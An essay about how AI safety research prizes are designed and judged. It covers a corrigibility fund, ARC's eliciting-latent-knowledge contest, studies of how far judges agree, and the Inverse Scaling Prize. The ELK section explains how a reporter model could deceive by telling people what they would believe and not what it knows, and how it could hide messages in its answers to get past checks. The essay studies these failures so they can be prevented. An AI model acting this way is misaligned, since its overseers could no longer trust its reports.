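Suppose Mara, the invented researcher from the essay contest example, is considering a paper on corrigibility that would cost her $8,000 in lost work. The fund's first two payments came to $75,000 for about a dozen teams, or roughly $6,000 each. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the fund will still have money when she finishes. If it does, she thinks there is an 80% chance that Harms will notice her paper, and a 30% chance that Harms will reward it after noticing it. Her expected winnings are therefore about $1,000, so she will write the paper only if she mostly wants to write it anyway.

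Her doubt about the money is reasonable. The fund has said it is not guaranteed to last, though Harms intends to reward work from earlier years if it does.

Harms may also overlook good work. Hudson's paper appeared in October 2025, and Harms admitted some embarrassment at missing it then. It won the largest prize Harms has described so far, but a paper by someone with fewer connections might go unnoticed. Emailed suggestions reduce this risk, though they favor researchers who know the fund exists.

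A sponsor can also change a prize's terms without breaking a contract. The fund had announced its 2026 prizes for research done in 2026, but in September Harms chose to reward work from the last few years as well. This benefited Hudson, but a researcher who had started a project in July, expecting to compete only with that year's work, faced more competition.

The judge's taste may matter most, since there is only one judge. The fund is unlikely to reward ideas that do not fit current machine learning, or theory that Harms considers too esoteric to interest people who make decisions about real AI systems. To limit favoritism, Harms, who works at MIRI, will not give money to relatives or to anyone currently at MIRI, whatever the quality of their work. Lightcone formally approves every award, although Harms says that in practice the fund has one manager.

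There is also evidence that Harms pays people who disagree. Harms set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility before the September awards, and was publicly debating Hudson over what "corrigibility" should mean at about the time Hudson won. These choices cost money, so they are better evidence of fairness than a promise to be open-minded.

Harms's experience with the fund's grants shows how researchers might respond as the prizes become better known. In the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms worried that publishing so many personal views would lead people to tailor their writing to them. Some applicants did cite Harms's work superficially, in passages Harms suspected were written by AI. Harms also had an AI model, Claude, assess 93 applications separately. Its ratings matched Harms's in 73% of cases, but Harms had rejected about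 three-quarters of the applications and noted that rating every one "Not Promising" would have produced more agreement. After reconsidering the serious disagreements, Harms came to agree with Claude on most of them. Harms has not described a similar check for the prizes.

Researchers need less trust in a sponsor that gives grants, because it pays them before they do the work. In its first round of grants, the Corrigibility Research Fund paid $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, including $20,000 to Hudson's new research group. The fund takes the risk instead, and Harms expects that some of the newcomers it funded may produce little. Harms hopes that researchers will start a project on a grant and later win a prize for it. A grant would help Mara with the costs she cannot afford to risk, but only if Harms accepts her application.

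## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge: judging by counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ways to train an AI system to report what it knows. Christiano had also funded the AI Alignment Prize, but this contest was much larger and covered a single problem. Nobody could score the entries automatically, but the judges published a list of objections in advance and promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that they thought survived all of them.

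### The guarded diamond

The problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and traps too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions that lead to a video they would rate highly.

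Some actions produce a video that looks fine even though the diamond isn't safe. The system might find a plan in which a thief takes the diamond while the camera shows old footage of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone, though nobody watching the video could tell. This is its latent knowledge, and eliciting it means getting the system to report it when asked.

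ARC's starting idea was to attach a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions about them. People would train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it answered hard ones honestly too. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal account into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

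| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | It is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows old footage | It is safe | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last case, which people cannot use for training because they would label it wrongly. If such a case were included with the wrong label, training would favor the simulator.

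Translating the predictor's knowledge may be harder than imitating a person, even though the predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, because its concepts might be nothing like ours. In one of ARC's examples, which Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells for general readers, the predictor tracks individual atoms, and the translator would have to find "the diamond" among them. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the predictor and people divide the world into different basic things.

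### How the judging rule worked

ARC tests ideas with a two-player game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a reporter that gives plainly wrong answers despite having the information to give right ones. The builder can argue that such a world is impossible or propose something else. The breaker doesn't have to show that the world is likely, because ARC wanted a method that would work however the AI system turned out to reason.

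The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* turned this game into a rule for judging, ELK being short for eliciting latent knowledge. It listed nine features that a difficult world might have. In one, translating the predictor's concepts takes far more computation than simulating a person. In another, nothing that anyone does after the tampering will reveal it. Judging an entry then took four steps:

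1. The entrant described a training method precisely enough for the judges to see how someone would carry it out.
2. The judges imagined a world with all nine features and asked whether the method could still produce a dishonest reporter.
3. If it could, the entry failed, unless the entrant had shown that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.
4. If the judges could break the method only by assuming something new about the world, the entry won at least $5,000.

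An entry could therefore win without solving the problem, as long as it forced the judges to think of a new objection. An entrant could also win by presenting a broad idea with a new argument that no version of it would work. ARC also offered to reply by email to rough outlines with verdicts such as "This might qualify", so that people could check an idea before spending days on an entry.

### One proposal, step by step

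The most popular idea in the contest relied on the fact that a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person would see. The simulator gives the same answers whether the diamond is safe or the camera is showing old footage, while a translator's answers would differ. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers varied more with the predictor's internal state.

ARC objected that a reporter can vary its answers at random, using the predictor's internal numbers to pick one of the many situations that a person would think consistent with the video. This objection was already on the list, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honorable mention, worth $1,000.

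Other entrants proposed rewarding useful variation in the reporter's answers. A second AI system would try to guess the predictor's internal numbers from those answers, and the reporter would be rewarded when the guesses were good. Honest answers should help because they describe what the predictor has worked out, while random answers should be nearly useless.

But the reporter could hide messages in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in four ways, each choice carries two bits, so 500 answers carry 1,000 bits, whatever they say about the diamond. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, such channels are essentially always available, so this objection assumed nothing substantially new about the world. Proposals that this objection defeated also got $1,000.

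Some entrants anticipated this. They restricted the wording, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers, and checked the answers against one another so that the reporter could not invent each one separately. To cheat under these restrictions, the reporter must hide its message in a complete and consistent story about the world. It could use facts that no other answer depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. An entrant can ban irrelevant questions, but when a person can't rule out tampering, there are also many relevant facts that the person can't settle, including whether tampering took place.

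ARC did not know whether a reporter could hide messages in this way efficiently. It had to assume so to break the proposal, and it counted this as a new pessimistic assumption. Entries that ARC could break only with this assumption won prizes, and at least one won $10,000. ARC listed 29 successful proposals by family, and 16 belonged to this family.

### What the rule settled

Under the rule, judges asked whether an objection on the list defeated a proposal, rather than whether the proposal was good. Entrants could read the list beforehand and check the judges' reasoning afterward. Judges in an ordinary essay contest can reject an entry as unimpressive, but here they needed an argument that the entrant could dispute in public.

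ARC had not promised a fixed total, so it saved money whenever it found that a proposal had failed. A published list of objections made it harder to reject good work to save money. The list did not make the prizes enforceable in court, and ARC stated that they were "awarded at our discretion".

The narrower question also had a drawback. ARC warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value, because some interesting ideas were defeated by an objection on the list. A proposal could also win because the only objections left were far-fetched. One family of winners proposed to compress the predictor's state so that it could still answer questions about the vault but no longer showed what a person would believe. ARC replied that the compressor might itself simulate a person and encode the result. It admitted that this might not be computationally feasible, and Astral Codex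 Ten called the scheme "heroically perverse". The proposals won because the judges needed such a far-fetched objection to defeat them.

### What the judges still had to decide

Deciding whether an objection is new takes judgment. Several entrants proposed to penalize a reporter for reading too much of the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a simulator and a translator need different parts of it. ARC's objection to one version had the same structure as an objection in its original report but differed technically. The judges found it unclear whether that version deserved a prize. In most cases they did not have to decide, because the entries had other ingredients that only a more complicated objection could defeat.

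Entrants also argued about what the existing objections covered. In the comments under the Alignment Research Center's contest post, one entrant described submitting a proposal to reward the predictor for having internal workings that researchers find easy to read, so that the mismatch of concepts would never arise. ARC thought its report had already dealt with this by arguing that the most accurate predictor may be one that nobody can understand, so a developer who insists on a readable one will lose to a competitor who does not.

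The entrant replied that this seemed to rule out every proposal, since each gives up some efficiency to get honesty. ARC answered that the loss of efficiency depends on which part changes. If training the reporter takes 10% as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's share adds only another 10%, whereas interfering with the predictor could make the whole system much worse. For this contest, being competitive therefore mainly meant leaving the predictor's training alone.

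That distinction is reasonable, but the contest announcement had not spelled it out. It was evidently not absolute either, since the strategies ARC later discussed under the heading of prizes included one that trains the predictor itself to hand part of its work to a model of human reasoning.

Judges can also misread an entry. After the results came out, a prizewinner argued that the stated objection did not apply to another of their proposals. Christiano restated the proposal in a form that he thought failed, and the author said he had misunderstood it. Several messages later, Christiano realized that he had been looking at a different submission by the same person. He then sketched another objection, modeled on one in ARC's report, and conceded that it was not yet a formal description. The mistake may have had little effect on the prize money, since the author already had a prize and ARC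 did not pay separately for each entry. But it was found only because the author kept arguing the point in public.

ARC acknowledged making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It apologized for mistakes but did not plan to correct them because it lacked the time. Xu was doing all the reviewing in January, so ARC could not see where another judge might have disagreed.

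ARC could also add objections during the contest. When several people sent in similar ideas, it could publish the idea with an objection to it, which later entrants also had to answer. An idea that would have won a prize in the first week might therefore not have won one in the last week.

### Who won, and how much

ARC began by awarding retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000, totaling $11,000, to four people who had already proposed approaches without entering the contest. One of them thought an earlier comment by Scott Viteri had made them about twice as likely to come up with their idea, and asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the prize.

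The first evaluation covered entries submitted before January 14. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000. ARC counted eight winners, but its list has only seven different names, one of which appears twice. Sam Marks received the largest prize, $20,000, for proposing to penalize reporters that change their answers abruptly when the world has changed only slightly.

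Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and could not receive a prize. Excluding him removed any doubt about whether the judges had favored him. However, a strict rule against conflicts of interest can also deny a contestant money for good work.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is more than four times what the AI Alignment Prize paid over its four rounds.

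Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which ARC had reserved for a proposal that it had not considered before and that either seemed sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. ARC was surprised by how good the entries were, but found that most explored approaches it had also considered. Entrants couldn't check this, because only ARC knew what it had already considered. The counterexample rule therefore constrained ARC's decisions about the $5,000 prizes much more than its decision about the $50,000 prize.

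### What entering cost

ARC paid the retroactive winners at the start and announced the first $70,000 in prizes about three weeks before the final deadline, which should have reassured people about entering. More than 160 proposals fell outside that first evaluation. The early payments may have encouraged some of them, though people tend to submit close to the deadline anyway.

ARC was less reassuring about dates, at first saying that it would judge entries until the end of January but might stop sooner. One reader replied that this made them significantly more hesitant, because they could do a lot of work and then find the contest closed. ARC moved the deadline to February 10 and later to February 15.

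The hours people reported varied widely. Karnofsky, who has almost no formal technical education but had often discussed AI safety with Christiano, estimated that his proposals took 20 to 30 hours. Had he been eligible, he would have earned at least $500 an hour. An experienced alignment researcher spent about five hours on ARC's report and one hour on a proposal and an objection to it. Ajeya Cotra, who had helped write the report, guessed that someone like her would need about 20 hours for an even chance of winning $5,000, or an expected $125 an hour before counting the larger prizes.

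These people knew the subject or the judges unusually well. The average award across all 197 proposals was about $1,390, or roughly $70 an hour if each took 20 hours. According to Astral Codex Ten, winners could also get a free trip to California to meet one another and a chance at a job with ARC. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later wrote research posts for ARC.

A rule that makes winning look easy can deter careful people as well as attract careless ones. Some people stayed out of the contest because they doubted their own understanding. A machine learning engineer thought of two strategies within two hours of reading, assumed they must have misunderstood something, and held back to avoid wasting the judges' time. ARC encouraged them to send the ideas in.

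### What became of the ideas

None of the winning proposals solved the problem. When ARC announced the results in March 2022, it published an objection to each family of winning proposals. Xu later wrote that a simple trick evidently would not solve the problem, but put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three.

Astral Codex Ten quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubted that a solution would help much. He thought an AI system might suddenly become far more capable and begin to use concepts that its reporter could not interpret. The reporter would then fail when people most needed it. If the reporter became more capable at the same time, people would need a way to keep it honest too.

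Some entrants wanted to train a model on the judgments of better and better evaluators, label each judgment with how good the evaluator was, and then ask for the judgment of a near-perfect evaluator. ARC objected that the model might behave badly when given a label that never occurred in its training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a similar method for language models, which train under several levels of oversight and then have to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. It would be natural to test whether ARC's objection applies to this method too.

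In 2022 ARC told entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would have to look inside the model. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this claim. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, without making a mistake. A model trained on those labels might learn to recognize correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies fit the training data perfectly, and they give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

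The theorem covers any training method that relies only on feedback about a model's behavior and does not otherwise favor one fully capable model over another. No such method can guarantee an honest model if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training. ARC's judges had to find a separate objection to each family of proposals, whereas the theorem applies to a whole class of methods at once.

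However, Friedl and colleagues' result shows only that a dishonest model is possible, not how likely one is. It does not apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings. They also assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, whereas all of ARC's objections depended on a mismatch between human and AI concepts.

Experiments on current models are more encouraging, though they do not test the hard case. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity recovered correct answers even when the model's stated answers were wrong. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from a model to infer what it believed about each case, then asked it directly for a probability. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred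 belief. Their statements therefore agree with the rest of their behavior, but a model that always reported what people would believe might pass the same test.

In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for steering models on tasks that people cannot supervise. No method did reliably well on all three of the realistic difficulties they tested.

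### ARC's move to a scored contest

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center published a paper on the presumption of independence, the practice of assuming two things are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. The center described the paper's question as central to its approach to latent knowledge. In 2025 it settled on a goal that is easier to measure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that the center now tries to estimate a neural network's average behavior from the network's structure, more accurately than by running it on random inputs.

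ARC's example is a disaster that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to catch it. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million trials. The harder problem is that a clever system might fool whatever is supposed to detect the disaster. That problem is closer to the diamond example, and ARC mostly left it for later.

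In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest on this goal with AIcrowd, a company that hosts such competitions. Entrants receive the numbers that define a randomly generated neural network and have to predict its average output within a limit on computation. The entry with the lowest mean squared error wins, as in the Netflix Prize. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promises at least $100,000 over the later rounds. ARC was pleased that it could now make progress on some of its core problems by improving a well-defined number, and it encouraged entrants to use language models.

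In a footnote, ARC describes its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". That fits the 2022 rules, which listed helping people understand the problem as a major purpose of the contest. ARC still offers a judged prize, a second one for its favorite new algorithm among the entrants' technical reports. It also warned entrants that the tool for counting their computation was easy to cheat, so someone will have to check for cheating.

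## How far judges of research agree

ARC's judges could check each entry against a list of objections. Most panels have no such list and must judge which entry is better, and researchers who read the same work often disagree about that.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how often judges of AI safety research agree. Their test has 92 pairs of research proposals, and in each pair an experienced researcher has marked one proposal as clearly better. Other researchers preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and random guessing would give 50%.

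### How the researchers made the labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic, an AI company. A language model inferred questions that might have prompted them, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. The result was 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 questions. All describe experiments, so the test does not cover conceptual alignment research, where agreement may well be lower.

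Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, read the proposals, with four assigned to each question. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Reading and discussion took about ten minutes per proposal in total.

The two pairs never spoke to each other, so comparing their scores shows how far people agree without persuading each other. The table gives the share of comparisons in which a researcher and someone from the other pair preferred the same proposal.

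| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Discussion did not help overall, and the drop to 49% is small enough to be noise. Discussion seems to have helped only when a researcher was strongly confident afterward, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

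Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings. In 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Careful judges can avoid the first two causes but can still disagree for either of the last two.

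### What the 77% measures

To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept only clear cases, in which one researcher scored two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both after discussion. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, leaving 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues then estimated how often other people would agree with these labels. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, so researchers from the other discussion pair had scored both. In the remaining 74, the proposals answered different questions, and often no outside researcher had read both. For those, they randomly picked one outside researcher's score for each proposal and treated the higher score as a preference. Seven pairs tied, and the outside scores matched the label in 77% of the other 85.

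This method probably understates agreement a little, because one person's 3 may be another person's 4. The LessWrong version of *TASTE* reports 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals. The limit of ten appearances also meant that some pairs had to be dropped, and the choice of which ones was somewhat arbitrary. When Baig and colleagues dropped pairs at random instead, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

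The fact that these were the easy cases matters more for a prize. A panel can usually tell a strong essay from a weak one, but then has to choose between the best two or three. Baig and colleagues filtered out close comparisons like these, and on the unfiltered proposals their researchers agreed about half the time.

The labels also come mostly from two of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92, and the other supplied 27. Four supplied none.

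### AI models as judges

Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning before answering and 60% when it did the most. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times out of twenty.

Some of the models' errors would also be a problem for a sponsor who used the models to judge a prize. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, but that is only about three more correct answers.

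A reader on LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgments and the models could not. One of the authors accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but added that the models could use their reasoning time however they liked, and that letting two people talk for under an hour gives them only a modest advantage.

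Models do much better when the results are measured. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model or expert chose which experiments to run and was scored on how much computing it took to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of the advantage is uncertain, but the whole 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 4.37) favors the model.

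One explanation is that models are good at choosing experiments but bad at judging which projects are worth doing. Another is that the TASTE labels partly record the preferences of a small group, and a model could have different preferences without being a worse judge. The labels cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody has carried out the 50 projects to see which were worthwhile.

### What happened when two committees read the same papers

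In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, divided their reviewers into two committees and had both review the same random tenth of the submissions. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 26%.

That rate of disagreement sounds tolerable only because both committees rejected most papers. Each accepted a little under a quarter, and each rejected more than half of what the other accepted. If they had accepted papers by lottery at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35% of papers and rejected a little over three-quarters of each other's choices. The committees agreed more often than that, but not by as much as authors would hope.

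Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had chaired the 2014 program, returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They found no correlation between scores and later citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but if the conclusion holds for prizes, judges can be trusted to reject weak entries but are much less reliable at picking the winner.

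The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the two committees disagreed on 23%. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues estimated in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its reviews again. They also found that accepting fewer papers would make the results more arbitrary, and a prize that picks one winner from 40 entries is far more selective than a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions.

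### How much a panel helps

Nobody knows which proposals in TASTE were really better, so the test cannot show how often a judge is right. Suppose, though, that a judge picks the better of two entries with probability p, and that three judges decide separately and take a majority vote. The panel is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The sum is

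3p² − 2p³

This gives 87% at p = 0.77 and 65% at p = 0.6. The table extends the calculation to larger panels and to judges who are right 53% of the time.

| Judges on the panel | Each is right 53% of the time | Each is right 60% of the time | Each is right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| 5 | 56% | 68% | 92% |
| 9 | 57% | 73% | 97% |

Adding judges helps most when each judge is already fairly good. On close calls, where a judge is right little more than half the time, nine judges reading every essay do hardly better than one.

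Choosing among many entries is also harder than choosing between two. In a knockout among 32 essays with one judge per match, the best essay has to win five matches. If it has a 77% chance of winning each one, its chance of winning the prize is about 27%. Panels of three judges raise this to 49%. Both figures are too high, because the later matches would be between good essays and therefore harder to judge.

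### When judges share a taste

The calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that all three trained in the same research group and prefer experiments to arguments. In half of all comparisons, this shared preference decides all three votes, and it favors the better entry 77% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently and are each right 77% of the time. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the panel is now right 82% of the time instead of 87%. A panel of a thousand such judges would be right only 88.5% of the time, because in half the comparisons they would all vote the same way and be right 77% of the time.

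The judges with the shared taste also agree with each other more. Two judges who are each right 77% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, are both right or both wrong in 65% of comparisons. Judges with the shared taste agree in 82%. A sponsor who compared the two panels and chose the one with more agreement would choose the worse one.

This also affects how to read the 77% agreement in TASTE. If the researchers' mistakes were unrelated, that figure would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But all ten came from two organizations in the same field, a research center and a fellowship program, so some of their agreement may come from shared habits. Baig and colleagues warn that these researchers may not be representative of the field.

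A sponsor can make judges less likely to all make the same mistake by choosing ones who disagree about how to do research, though the panel will then argue more and look less sure of itself.

### What the choice of judges does to contestants

Contestants respond to judges' tastes before anyone reads an entry. Mara, the invented entrant from the essay contest, would give up $8,000 of paid work to compete for $50,000. Her essay would consist of careful definitions. If the judge likes that kind of work, she has a 40% chance of winning, for an expected $20,000. If the judge prefers proposals that an engineer could try, her chance is 10%, for an expected $5,000.

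When the foundation keeps the judge's name secret and the potential entrant thinks the two kinds of judge equally likely, her chance of winning is 25% and she enters. When it names a judge who prefers engineering, she stays out. Naming judges in advance spares people wasted work, but it also narrows the field to those who already think like the judges, so the sponsor never sees an essay that might have changed the judges' minds.

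Entrants who do compete have a reason to study the judges instead of the problem, because they can score well by learning a judge's tastes from the judge's recent papers. The AI models in TASTE did something similar. When Baig and colleagues gave them examples of earlier preferences, the models often used simple rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher liked. This improved some models' scores and lowered others. Since two people supplied 65 of the 92 labels, a model that learned their tastes would score well without understanding research any better.

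### When entries become cheap to write

If entering costs each entrant $4,000 in lost work, the foundation's $30,000 prize supports seven entrants. At four hours per essay, a judge needs 28 hours to read all seven.

Suppose a language model can write a passable essay and entering costs only $40 in time and computing. If every entry had the same chance of winning, up to 750 people could enter before the average entrant lost money. Reading their essays would take 3,000 hours. At $50 an hour, one judge would cost $150,000, five times the prize. Most of these entries would have no real chance against a serious essay, but the judge would have to read at least part of each one to find that out.

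The curl project ran into this problem with a prize that was easier to judge. Its volunteers maintain a free program that moves data over the internet, and for years the project paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, ended the payments in January 2026 after a flood of bad reports, many of them written with AI. By his count, fewer than 5% of reports described a real flaw in 2025, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Although the existence of a flaw is a factual question, unlike the merit of an essay, a person still had to investigate each report. The project still accepted reports after that, but ending the payments removed part of the reward for good ones as well as the reason to send bad ones.

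Conferences face the same pressure. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The organizers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. If three members of the 99-person committee read each paper, 1,600 submissions would mean about 48 papers per member, up from 24. Outside reviewers share the work, but they must come from the same field.

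The new rules limit each author to five submissions and require authors to give their names and post their papers publicly. The AI Alignment Prize allowed only one entry per person in its last round. Such limits only work if people use their real names, because otherwise one person could enter under many names. But naming authors rules out the blind review that Letina and colleagues recommend to guard against favoritism. STOC accepted this partly because it wanted authors to stand behind their work, and partly because knowing who the authors are makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

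Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* sets its length at 20 to 30 minutes, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to appear on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch, though they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video therefore takes every author several hours, but reviewers need to spend time on it only if they have doubts. The rule makes entering harder without charging a fee, and it demands more effort from someone who would have to learn the argument first. It may also hurt good researchers who speak badly.

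An essay prize could easily copy the video rule. It could also charge an entry fee, which Taylor's model supports for other reasons. A $1,000 fee would cut the number of entrants from 750 to 28 and more than cover the cost of reading their essays. But it would also put off people who distrust the sponsor or have no savings.

For 2027, ICLR, a machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. This limits submissions from newcomers, whose work reviewers know least about. The rule would be an odd choice for a prize, because a sponsor that already knew who could do the research might as well give them a grant.

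Judges can use AI too. STOC allows its reviewers to do so, but expects them to evaluate the papers themselves and to say how AI helped. If a sponsor used a model to cut 750 essays to 20, and the model picked the better of two proposals only 60% of the time, it would often discard the best essay. Models are probably more useful for catching a misread passage or finding earlier work that a judge has missed. Misreadings and missed earlier work accounted for about a quarter of the disagreements among the TASTE researchers.

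## Top prizes left unawarded: the Inverse Scaling Prize and XPRIZE Wildfire

If the threshold for a top prize is a matter of judgment, the judges may decide that even the best entry does not meet it. Neither the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–2023 nor XPRIZE Wildfire, which announced its results in September 2026, awarded its top prize, though both gave smaller awards.

### A contest for tests that larger models fail

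Language models usually improve as developers train them with more data and computing power. In 2022 a group of researchers, many of them at New York University and the nonprofit FAR AI, offered prizes for examples of the opposite, which they called inverse scaling. They suspected that training a model to predict human writing could also produce unwanted behaviors that become stronger as the model gets larger.

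In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest they ran. Each entrant submitted a test of at least 300 questions with answers, a graph of how different sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 performed on it, and an argument for why the test mattered. One winning test told the model to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder", the ending from their training data.

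The organizers offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each, for a maximum of $250,000. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* advertised a "$100k grand prize + $150k in additional prizes". In the full rules, the organizers wrote "up to" and warned that some prizes might go unawarded.

### Which criteria were measured and which were judged

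The organizers published a rubric with six criteria, each with a lower and a higher standard. An entry had to meet the lower standard on all six to win a third prize and the higher standard on all six to win the grand prize.

| Criterion | Standard for a third prize | Standard for the grand prize | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Results get worse fairly steadily as models grow | Results get worse at every step | Measured |
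| Generality | Happens in some public and some private models | Happens in every model tested | Measured |
| Reproducibility | Weaker trend in a new test built from the entrant's description | Trend at least as strong in the new test | Mostly measured |
| Importance | Fairly convincing | Very convincing, with significant implications for making models safe | Judged |
| Novelty | New and somewhat surprising | New, surprising and instructive | Judged |
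| Coverage | Examples of several kinds | Examples of almost every important kind | Judged |

The AI companies Anthropic and DeepMind ran the tests on private models so that entrants could not choose questions that the public models happened to get wrong. Netflix kept its test ratings hidden for a similar reason. The organizers published the results, but losing entrants could not rerun the tests on the private models.

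The organizers also had to check the answers, since a test with "true" and "false" switched would automatically show inverse scaling. Paid workers answered at least 50 questions from each winning test, and their answers matched the entrant's 98% to 100% of the time.

According to McKenzie and colleagues, a panel of reviewers scored each entry to the Inverse Scaling Prize from 1 to 5 on strength, dangerous behavior, insight into models' failures, novelty, surprisingness and coverage. The organizers made the final decisions. Of the six criteria, only strength is close to a measurement. An entry could be ruled out on the rubric's measured criteria, but how high a tier it reached depended on the reviewers' opinions.

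### Why nobody won more than $5,000

The contest drew 99 submissions in two rounds. The organizers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no second or grand prizes. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tests showed inverse scaling without showing that the failure would matter much in the real world. In *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, the organizers wrote that they had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would justify the grand prize. The top prizes therefore went unawarded mainly because submissions fell short on importance, which was a judged criterion.

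One winning entry shows that the rubric left room for interpretation. Sicong Huang and Daniel Wurgaft tested whether models accept a simple logical argument: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet. McKenzie and colleagues report strong inverse scaling on every model evaluated for the contest, which matches the grand-prize standard for generality. A second prize required meeting all the lower standards and "some" of the higher ones. If one was enough, the entry arguably deserved the $20,000 second prize, though the organizers could reply that "some" means more than one. A weakness of the test was that the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model could score very high or very low simply by preferring one word.

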